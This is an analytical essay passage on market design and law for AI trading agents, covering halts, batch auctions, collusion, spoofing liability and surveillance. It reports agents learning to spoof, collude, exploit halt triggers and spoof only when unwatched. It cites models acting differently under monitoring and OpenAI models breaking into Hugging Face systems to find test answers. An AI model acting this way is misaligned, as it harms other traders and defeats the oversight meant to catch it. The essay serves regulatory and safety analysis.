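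- Without a halt, the fund could sell at $94 during the fall. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 97 + 0.4 × 94, or $95.80, so the fund waits.
- With a halt, the fund would be stuck until trading resumed and expects to get only $92. Waiting is then worth $95.00, so the fund sells now.

If many owners sell to avoid being caught in a trading halt, their sales can trigger it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived this effect from a model of rational investors in which volatility rises sharply near the trigger, making a halt more likely. They report that market data fit these predictions.

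Trading halts have a mixed record. On 27 October 1997, US trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index had fallen 4.5%. A federal Working Group reported that prices fell rapidly once trading resumed, triggering a second breaker at 7.2%. China's breakers did worse in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both breakers triggered on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators then suspended the system. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility. Because the two triggers were close together, investors who hadn't sold by the end of the first halt had good reason to sell quickly, before the second trigger closed the market.

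Evidence from March 2020 is more favourable. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that selling pressure in US shares eased after the halts and that traders had held back from aggressive trading just before them. The exchanges have an interest in this conclusion, but *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) also found that trading slowed as prices approached the trigger, regardless of how much high-frequency trading there was. By contrast, *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that prices moved faster beforehand, though most of these markets were calmer afterwards.

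Faster price movement before a halt is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because halts happen only when prices move fast. Bad news can cause both the acceleration and the halt. Calm after a halt doesn't clearly show that the halt worked either, since some panics would have ended anyway. The best reading is that halts often help, especially when an error or a temporary lack of buyers caused the price move, but that badly spaced triggers can cause a rush to sell.

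When bad news is real, a trading halt mainly delays the move to a new price. Winkelmann (2025) found that S&P 500 futures systematically overshot after news that triggered circuit breakers. In a simulation of mistaken sell orders, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that price limits, which forbid trades beyond a set price, reduced the fall about as much as halts did. But under the price limit, unfilled sell orders piled up and blocked the recovery.

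### Auctions instead of races

Halts respond to trouble after it has begun. Another approach is to change the everyday trading rules so that some kinds of exploitation are no longer profitable. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed the best-known version in 2015, after studying price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. As competitors got faster, the typical gap's duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit per contract traded hardly changed.

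In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds. Nobody can see the new orders until the interval ends. The exchange then executes all trades at the single price where supply meets demand.

In the earlier latency race, a market maker was offering 200 shares at $100.01 each when news raised their value to $100.05. Three other firms, all as fast as the market maker, wanted to buy them.

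| | Continuous trading | Batch auction |
|---|---|---|
| Can the market maker cancel in time? | In one race out of four | Almost always |
| If not, what do the buyers compete on? | Speed | Price |
| What price do the shares sell for? | $100.01 | $100.04 or $100.05 |
| What does the market maker lose? | $8 | $2 at most |

In the auction, the three firms want 600 shares between them, but only 200 are for sale. A firm that bids $100.02 will lose to one that bids $100.03, so the price rises until there is almost no profit left. Being faster still helps if news arrives just before the interval ends, but a firm that is 100 microseconds faster than the market maker has an advantage only in the last 100 microseconds, or 0.1% of each 100-millisecond interval.

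Batch auctions should also make spoofing riskier. A fake bid must be visible to influence other traders, and in this design it becomes visible only after an auction in which someone could have sold to the spoofer. Batch auctions do little against false news, because every agent that believes the same report can still sell in the same auction.

Exchanges have tried batch auctions, but rarely as their only way of trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders every few seconds for years before switching to continuous trading in March 2020. Cboe's European exchange runs auctions of up to 100 milliseconds alongside its continuous order books. Traders can choose either, so races still occur in the continuous books. Aquilina and colleagues assumed that races would disappear entirely when they estimated a 17% saving in trading costs for London.

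### Speed bumps and random delays

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The US exchange IEX delays them by 350 microseconds, using a coil of optical fibre. The delay protects orders that IEX reprices automatically, because IEX can update them while a fast trader's order is still in the coil. It doesn't help the market maker in the example cancel its offer, because everyone's messages, including cancellations, wait equally long.

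An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would trade immediately, so market makers can cancel their quotes without waiting. Even a one-millisecond delay would be decisive in London, where the winners of speed races most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds. But the delay also makes displayed quotes less reliable. When a fund sends orders to several exchanges, market makers on the exchange with the speed bump may react to its trades elsewhere and cancel their quotes before its order executes.

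Canada's TSX Alpha exchange introduced a delay of this kind in 2015, with a random length of one to three milliseconds. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha avoided trading with better-informed investors, which left other exchanges with more of those trades and raised costs overall. Researchers at the Bank of Canada, however, found no evidence of higher costs across the market. Alpha also changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so the delay's effect is harder to isolate.

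Some designs use random ordering instead. In 2013, the currency platform EBS began collecting orders for a few milliseconds and shuffling each group before processing it. Arriving a microsecond earlier then gives no advantage, but the market maker isn't fully protected. If its cancellation and three buy orders are in the same group, it still loses three times out of four, and the winner still pays only $100.01. A batch auction protects the market maker by making the buyers compete on price.

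### Making rivals harder to watch

Brunnermeier suggests using batch auctions, random clearing times and less detailed public data to disrupt collusion. If traders can't quickly tell who has stopped colluding, they can't easily punish that trader. Brunnermeier also suggests requiring firms to use different AI designs.

Dou and colleagues' first study gives some support to the idea of limiting data. In a market with little noise, their programs stopped colluding when the researchers hid the last price. However, that market already worked like a batch auction, since all orders in a round traded together at one price, and the programs still learned price-trigger collusion when they could see the last price. Batching is therefore unlikely to prevent such collusion unless the exchange also publishes less about the result. Hiding prices wouldn't stop over-pruning, because programs that over-prune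 don't react to each other.

Less detailed data also has drawbacks for honest traders. Guo and colleagues' results from Shenzhen suggest that it could make prices slightly less accurate, and some firms might pay for private data sources that others can't afford. An exchange would do better to delay details that help firms identify rivals, such as individual orders, than to delay prices.

### When agents learn the halt rule

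Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to understand what is happening. But he warns that AI traders can learn to exploit the rules for halts. They might push a price towards the level that triggers a halt, use a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions that profit from the reopening auction.

Suppose a share trades at $95.30, and trading in it will pause if the price falls to $95. An agent has already bet against a similar company by selling 10,000 of its shares short, meaning that it borrowed and sold them and must buy them back later. The agent spends $900 pushing the first share down to $95. Nervous investors sell the second company's shares, which fall by 20 cents, and the agent makes $2,000 on its bet. An exchange that checks only trading in the first share would see the agent losing money.

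Investors have exploited daily price limits without AI. Chinese exchanges prevent most shares from rising or falling more than 10% in a day. A study described in VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* found that large investors tended to buy shares on the day the price reached the upper limit and sell them the next day, after the limit had attracted other buyers. A learning program could find this pattern by trial and error.

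Hiding the trigger might help, but a 2024 amendment to EU law, which member states had to adopt by September 2025, requires exchanges to publish the circumstances in which they halt trading and the principles behind their settings. Publishing this information helps honest traders plan, and Clapham found no magnet effect with either published or secret triggers. But those results come from markets without agents that deliberately test the rule. Exchanges could also base halts on volatility rather than a fixed price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that this weakens the magnet effect in theory, though an agent might learn to create volatility instead.

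### An off switch or a second market

Bank of England officials have shown interest in stronger controls. Breeden wants simulations to explore whether the market-wide safeguards she suggested are needed. On 30 September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for a kill switch too.

Brunnermeier thinks that switching off AI trading could make a crisis worse. It would interrupt hedges, trigger demands for more collateral and remove most of the liquidity, because algorithms provide most of it. If markets come to depend completely on AI, using the off switch may become impossible, so Brunnermeier calls it an illusion. *Frenemies at the gates*, a speech by a Bank of England official (Jackson, 2026), describes the growing importance of specialist electronic market makers, which is consistent with this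 concern.

This objection is much stronger against switching off only AI than against halting everyone. If AI market makers have to leave while people can still sell, prices may collapse for lack of buyers. A general halt stops buyers and sellers together, and nobody has to decide which programs count as AI. Market makers still have to return for the reopening auction, so a halt only postpones the problem if their models remain faulty.

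Brunnermeier proposes the separate, slower market mentioned earlier. If the fast market failed, regulators could switch it off and let essential trading move to the slow one. The drawback is that buyers and sellers would be split between two markets every day, even when the fast one was working. In the first order book example, a buyer of 600 shares paid $12 more than the shares were worth at the midpoint price. If half the sellers at each price moved to another market, and the next offer were at $100.06, that excess would rise to $20.

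Investors could avoid much of this cost by trading in both venues, but that would weaken the separation, because traders buying in one and selling in the other would spread a crash from the fast market to the slow one almost at once. If regulators forbade such trading, the same share could have two very different prices. A slow venue that holds an auction every minute might be a compromise. It wouldn't have to check whether a person or an AI had placed an order, and people would have time to think between auctions.

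The slow venue would also need enough traders. If it normally handles 5% of trading, it would have to handle 20 times its usual volume to replace the fast market. Even if it couldn't do that, it could still be useful for urgent trades, such as a pension fund's sale of shares to pay its members. Keeping it ready would probably require paying market makers to stay active there in quiet times, as power grid operators pay for spare capacity.

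Breeden's proposal covers limiting trading as well as stopping it, and limits may be better. In Wang and Saxena's market, spreading the agents' sales over ten minutes instead of four would more than halve the price fall needed to attract enough buyers. A temporary cap on how fast each firm's agents can sell could slow sales this much while leaving market makers' bids in place, though owners with good reasons to sell would have to wait a few minutes longer.

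## Manipulation law when no person intended it

Trading limits and halts reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't determine whether anyone has broken the law. A program can't pay a fine or go to prison, so a regulator or court has to hold a person or firm responsible. Under much of US law, liability depends on what somebody intended. Under EU law, it can also depend on how the trading affected other people, or was likely to.

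### Two legal tests

Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010. The statute defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, and the CFTC, the futures regulator, has said recklessness isn't enough. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that this intent is harder to analyse when no individual formed it.

The US has no separate spoofing statute for shares, as Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm* explains. The SEC relies on general bans on fraud and manipulation, mainly Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. A reckless trader ignores a danger so obvious that they must have been aware of it. The SEC can also bring some civil cases for negligence alone under Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act. It did so in 2020 against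 J.P. Morgan's brokerage over manipulative trading in US government bonds.

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), the test for manipulation starts with an order's effect. An order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The article covers cancelled orders and names algorithmic strategies. Traders have a defence if they show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice, but regulators have formally accepted very few. The maximum fine that regulators can impose on a firm must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. A separate directive requires member states to criminalise serious manipulation, but only if it was intentional.

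Suppose a firm trains an agent to maximise profit and nobody there mentions spoofing. Like the spoofer in the earlier example, the agent learns to bid for 1,800 shares, sell its own 200 when the price rises, and cancel the bid.

| Rule | What the authorities must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban (if the agent traded futures) | Somebody intended to cancel the bid | Very hard to prove |
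| US Section 10(b) | Somebody intended to deceive or was reckless | Depends on what staff knew |
| US Section 17(a)(3), civil cases only | The firm was negligent | Possible if it skipped obvious tests |
| EU MAR, administrative cases | The bid was likely to mislead | Probably a breach |
| EU criminal law | Somebody acted intentionally | Very hard to prove |

In the US, if the firm's surveillance flags the cancelled bids on Monday and a manager lets the agent continue on Tuesday, the SEC has a much better argument that the firm was reckless.

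The EU's effects test is easier to meet but harder to apply fairly. If a pension fund bids for 1,800 shares and cancels because of bad news, its order gives other traders the same signal as the agent's order. The fund can cite the news as its reason for cancelling, but the agent's owner may only be able to say that the order was profitable. So in practice, even an effects test often depends on why somebody placed an order.

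### How prosecutors proved intent

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person a US jury convicted under the 2010 ban. In 2011 he used two programs to make about $1.4 million in less than three months. They placed a small order that he wanted filled and large orders on the other side of the market, then quickly cancelled the large ones.

The main witness, the programmer who wrote the software, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The software fitted this description because it cancelled the large orders if any of them began to trade. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

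Coscia argued that honest traders also cancel most of their orders. The appeal court replied that honest traders cancel because of something that happens after they place the order, while Coscia never meant his large orders to trade. It unanimously upheld the conviction on 7 August 2017, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Coscia received a three-year sentence. The UK's FCA had already fined him about $900,000 in 2013 for similar trading on a London exchange, under an older law that also covered misleading effects.

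Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom US authorities charged over his orders on the day of the 2010 crash, also left a record of his instructions. In 2009 he asked a software supplier for a function that would cancel an order if the market got close to it. He later paid for a custom program that kept moving his large orders to the back of the queue. A trader who wants an order filled wants it at the front, so the program's design was evidence that he didn't want the orders to trade.

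Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built the custom program. In 2019 a judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. Building a tool that somebody else used for spoofing was not enough to convict him. A company that develops a general-purpose AI model would be even further removed from the trades, since the company may not know that a customer is using the model to trade.

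### What a self-taught agent leaves behind

Most of this evidence would be missing if an agent had taught itself to spoof.

| Evidence against Coscia and Sarao | Equivalent for a self-taught agent |
|---|---|
| Requests to programmers | An instruction to maximise profit |
| Code that cancels orders about to trade | Learned estimates or numerical weights |
| Testimony about the purpose of the design | Testimony about how staff chose the reward |
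| Records of orders and cancellations | The same records |

The order records would still show what the agent did. But a jury could infer Coscia's intent from his orders because he had chosen the rule that produced them, and nobody chose such a rule for the agent. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes the lawyer Joseph Hall as saying that manipulation law has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market. Another Davis Polk article in the same series says the regime depends on finding out "who decided what, and why".

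Inspecting the model may not help much. Law360's *Artificial Intent* noted in 2019 that even the designers of a neural network can't explain precisely how it produces a given outcome. Language models write out reasons, but Brunnermeier cautions that these are another output of the model and not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. He recommends checking them by changing the inputs and observing what the model does.

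An investigator could run the same kind of experiment on a trading agent. One copy would train in a simulator whose other traders respond to visible orders, and another in a simulator whose traders ignore them. If only the first copy learns to place large bids and cancel them, the bids are profitable because they influence other traders. This would be good evidence of what the bids are for, but not of what any employee intended. The experiment also requires the firm to have kept the right version of the agent. AFM therefore wants firms to record model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions.

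These gaps could also protect people who do intend to manipulate. Someone could deliberately train an agent in a simulator where spoofing is profitable, reward it only for profit, and then claim to be surprised when it spoofs. If the law excused all manipulation that agents teach themselves, that claim would be an easy defence. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who studies spoofing, says in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* that it would be foolish not to expect AI to enhance intentional manipulation.

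Tacit collusion leaves even less evidence. US competition law requires a "contract, combination or conspiracy", and the main EU ban covers agreements and concerted practices. Firms don't break either law just by adapting independently to each other's behaviour. Dou and colleagues' programs exchanged no messages and made no agreement, so an investigator would find no evidence of either in emails or code.

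Manipulation law doesn't fit this behaviour well either. A spoofer places misleading orders, whereas a colluding program mostly trades less than it would if it were competing. In the earlier example, two programs kept the price at $107 instead of $108 by buying only 350 contracts each, but every order was genuine. A regulator might argue that the programs held the price at an artificial level, which MAR also forbids, but it would have to show that $108 was the right price.

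### Liability without intent

Azzutti's dissertation on EU law, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), separates cases by how much people contribute to them. AI may be the victim of manipulation, cause it by accident, serve as a tool for a person who intends it, or learn it on its own. Existing law deals best with the person who uses AI as a tool. Azzutti proposes a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and a "multi-layered" system of criminal and administrative liability to cover more of the other cases.

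Brunnermeier suggests basing liability on outcomes when collusion leaves no evidence of intent. The same approach could apply to spoofing. A fine affects the firm that chooses a Q-learner's reward, even if it arrives years too late to affect what the Q-learner learns. A firm that is fined whenever its agent spoofs has a reason to penalise suspect orders during training, and it gains nothing by staying ignorant of what the agent does.

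It is hard to decide how much a firm should pay, and for what. In Byrd's 1,500-share runs, a fine based on the misled traders' losses would have been about 40 times a fine based on the spoofer's profit, because most of the money went to other traders who had done nothing wrong. Making the firm pay for all the losses might deter spoofing, but it could bankrupt a small firm over one undetected fault. Honest trades also move prices and cost other people money, so the law would still have to define which kinds of harm count. If market makers feared paying for every misleading price move, some would quote less.

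Brunnermeier also suggests reversing the burden of proof for collusion, so that a firm has to show its trading was legitimate. This makes sense because the firm has the model, the training records and the staff who built it. MAR's defence for legitimate reasons already works partly this way. However, the firm may not be able to explain its model any better than the regulator can.

The $112 example shows how hard such a case would be to judge. If a rival buys 350 contracts, a trader earns the most in that round by buying 425, for a profit of $1,806, while buying 350 earns $1,750. A regulator could ask why the program gave up $56. But an honest trader who overestimated price impact by 14% would also choose 350 contracts, and a risk-averse trader might too. A firm with good lawyers and detailed records would be more likely to prove its innocence than a smaller firm that had behaved just as well.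 In criminal cases, reversing the burden of proof would also conflict with the presumption of innocence.

Negligence is a compromise under which a firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care when it trained, tested and supervised the agent. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $50,000 test would remove a 2% chance of spoofing that costs other traders $5 million. The expected harm is $100,000, so a firm that skips the test is negligent. If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected harm is $25,000 and skipping the test is reasonable, although the victims would lose just as much if spoofing occurred.

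Published experiments make it harder for a firm to claim it couldn't have foreseen spoofing by an agent trained only on profit. The EU's trading-control rules already require firms to test their algorithms and monitor them for manipulation, which gives courts a starting point for judging reasonable care. AFM warns that later training can weaken safeguards that worked at first, so reasonable care probably includes testing again after every retraining. A negligence rule also has to penalise firms for failing to test, because otherwise a firm could reduce the evidence against it by not testing.

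Naming a responsible manager makes it clear whom to question. Jonathan Hall argued in his Bank of England speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for the difference, and can't excuse a failure by saying that the model behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it. UK regulators can already fine senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

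The phrase "reasonable steps" means this proposal also depends on a standard of care. Without one, a firm could name a junior employee with no power to stop the agent, and the real decision-makers would escape responsibility. A good rule would give the named person authority over the agent's reward, limits and off switch. Such a rule is harder to apply to retail customers, who may be the only people supervising their agents and are usually much less able to test them.

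The remaining proposal is meant to prevent manipulation rather than assign liability for it. Hall suggested training agents on the regulators' rulebook, the way Anthropic has trained language models to criticise and revise their own answers using written principles. He thought each firm would need to adapt the rules to its own models and keep reinforcing them, because a model that continues to learn can forget them. He was unsure whether regulators needed to require this, since managers are already responsible for their algorithms' compliance.

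Hall also wanted tests to show whether an agent values compliance itself or has only learned not to get caught. A firm could run the agent twice in the same simulated market, once with signs that surveillance is active and once without. If it spoofs only in the second run, it has learned to avoid detection. Passing isn't conclusive, because Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they had reason to think somebody was monitoring them.

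Rulebook training suits language models better than Q-learners, which learn from numerical rewards. If a ban depends on intent, the designer can't work out from it how many points to subtract for a particular bid. The designer has to use a detector, as Byrd did, and the agent may then learn a form of manipulation that the detector misses.

### How surveillance finds manipulation

Brokers and exchanges search order records for suspicious patterns, and MAR requires them to report both suspicious orders and suspicious trades. A simple rule might flag an account that repeatedly displays large bids, sells a small amount and then cancels the bids. More advanced systems learn from examples of normal and manipulative trading.

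Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms, because manipulation is rare. Suppose an exchange checks a million sequences of orders a day and 100 of them are spoofing. If its detector catches 90% of the spoofing and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, staff have to investigate about 1,090 alerts, of which only 90 are real. Raising the threshold for an alert would save them work but let more spoofing through.

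Manipulators can also adapt to the detector. In a 2020 paper, Wang and Wellman used one neural network to disguise a spoofer's orders as a market maker's and another to detect the spoofing. They measured in a simulated market whether the disguised orders still had a manipulative effect. These orders looked quite different from the original spoofing and followed the market maker's quoting patterns. They aimed to give detectors unfamiliar examples to learn from.

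Spoofers who disguise their orders as a market maker's quotes probably make less money. A market maker's quotes stay in the book long enough for others to trade with them, so a convincing imitation is more likely to be filled, which the spoofer doesn't want. By giving spoofers a reason to disguise their orders, surveillance can therefore reduce the profit from spoofing even when it doesn't catch anyone.

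A manipulator who uses several venues is harder to find. Suppose a program displays large bids for share-index futures on one exchange and sells a fund that tracks the same index on another. The first exchange's records contain cancelled orders but no profit, and the second's contain an ordinary sale. The US has a central record of orders for shares and listed options across exchanges, but it doesn't include futures. Azzutti lists the lack of cross-market supervision, missing data and reliance on the exchanges' cooperation as weaknesses in the EU, and recommends an EU-wide surveillance system.

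Manipulators can also spread their orders across accounts. Investigators could look for accounts that trade in the same pattern, but retail agents will make this less reliable. A thousand unrelated customers who use the same language model may trade alike without anyone coordinating them. A record of which agent placed each order, and who is responsible for that agent, would help investigators distinguish coordinated accounts from unrelated ones.

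Even with good records, cases can take years. The Chicago exchange contacted Sarao about his orders in 2010, but US authorities did not charge him until 2015. A learning agent could go through many versions in that time.

### Where regulators stand

In a position published in April 2026, the AFM holds firms fully accountable and proposes that every agent able to place, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", either a person or a company. Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status, so a firm couldn't escape responsibility by adding another layer of software. The AFM describes its study as exploratory, and the sponsor requirement isn't law.

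AFM also suggests that MAR may need a new interpretation to cover attacks on data. Article 12 applies to orders, trades and "any other behaviour", which could include planting false information for trading models to read. AFM wants supervisors to monitor how models behave in live markets rather than rely only on the safeguards that firms build in. It thinks authorities should define clear accountability standards before trading agents are widely used.

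ESMA has likewise said that firms using AI remain fully responsible for meeting their existing obligations, according to AFM. That 2024 statement was about AI in services for retail investors, so it doesn't settle how to judge an agent that learns to spoof. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, held a consultation in June 2026, but its recommendations don't bind national authorities.

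In the US, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in spring 2026 that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). A speech can't remove the requirement to prove intent or recklessness under Section 10(b), even if this one sounds close to imposing liability for outcomes. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) identifies proving intent as a key challenge when algorithms develop manipulative patterns by themselves.

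On 23 June, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent Atkins 13 questions about agentic trading and requested answers by 31 July. They asked what liability AI developers have, whether a broker's duties change when a customer connects an outside agent, whether similar agents could contribute to manipulation, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported no public reply as of 13 August, and none appears to have been published since. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA invites firms to describe how they use AI agents so that it can draw on their answers in future guidance.

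The question became more pressing in July, when OpenAI models looking for the answers to a test broke into part of the systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall considers how regulators might respond to a similar incident in the securities markets and whether anything can substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

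Atkins's principle also leaves open who has "deployed" a retail agent. A Robinhood customer chooses the goal, an outside company supplies the model and Robinhood carries out the orders. If the agent learned to spoof, each could argue that another was responsible.
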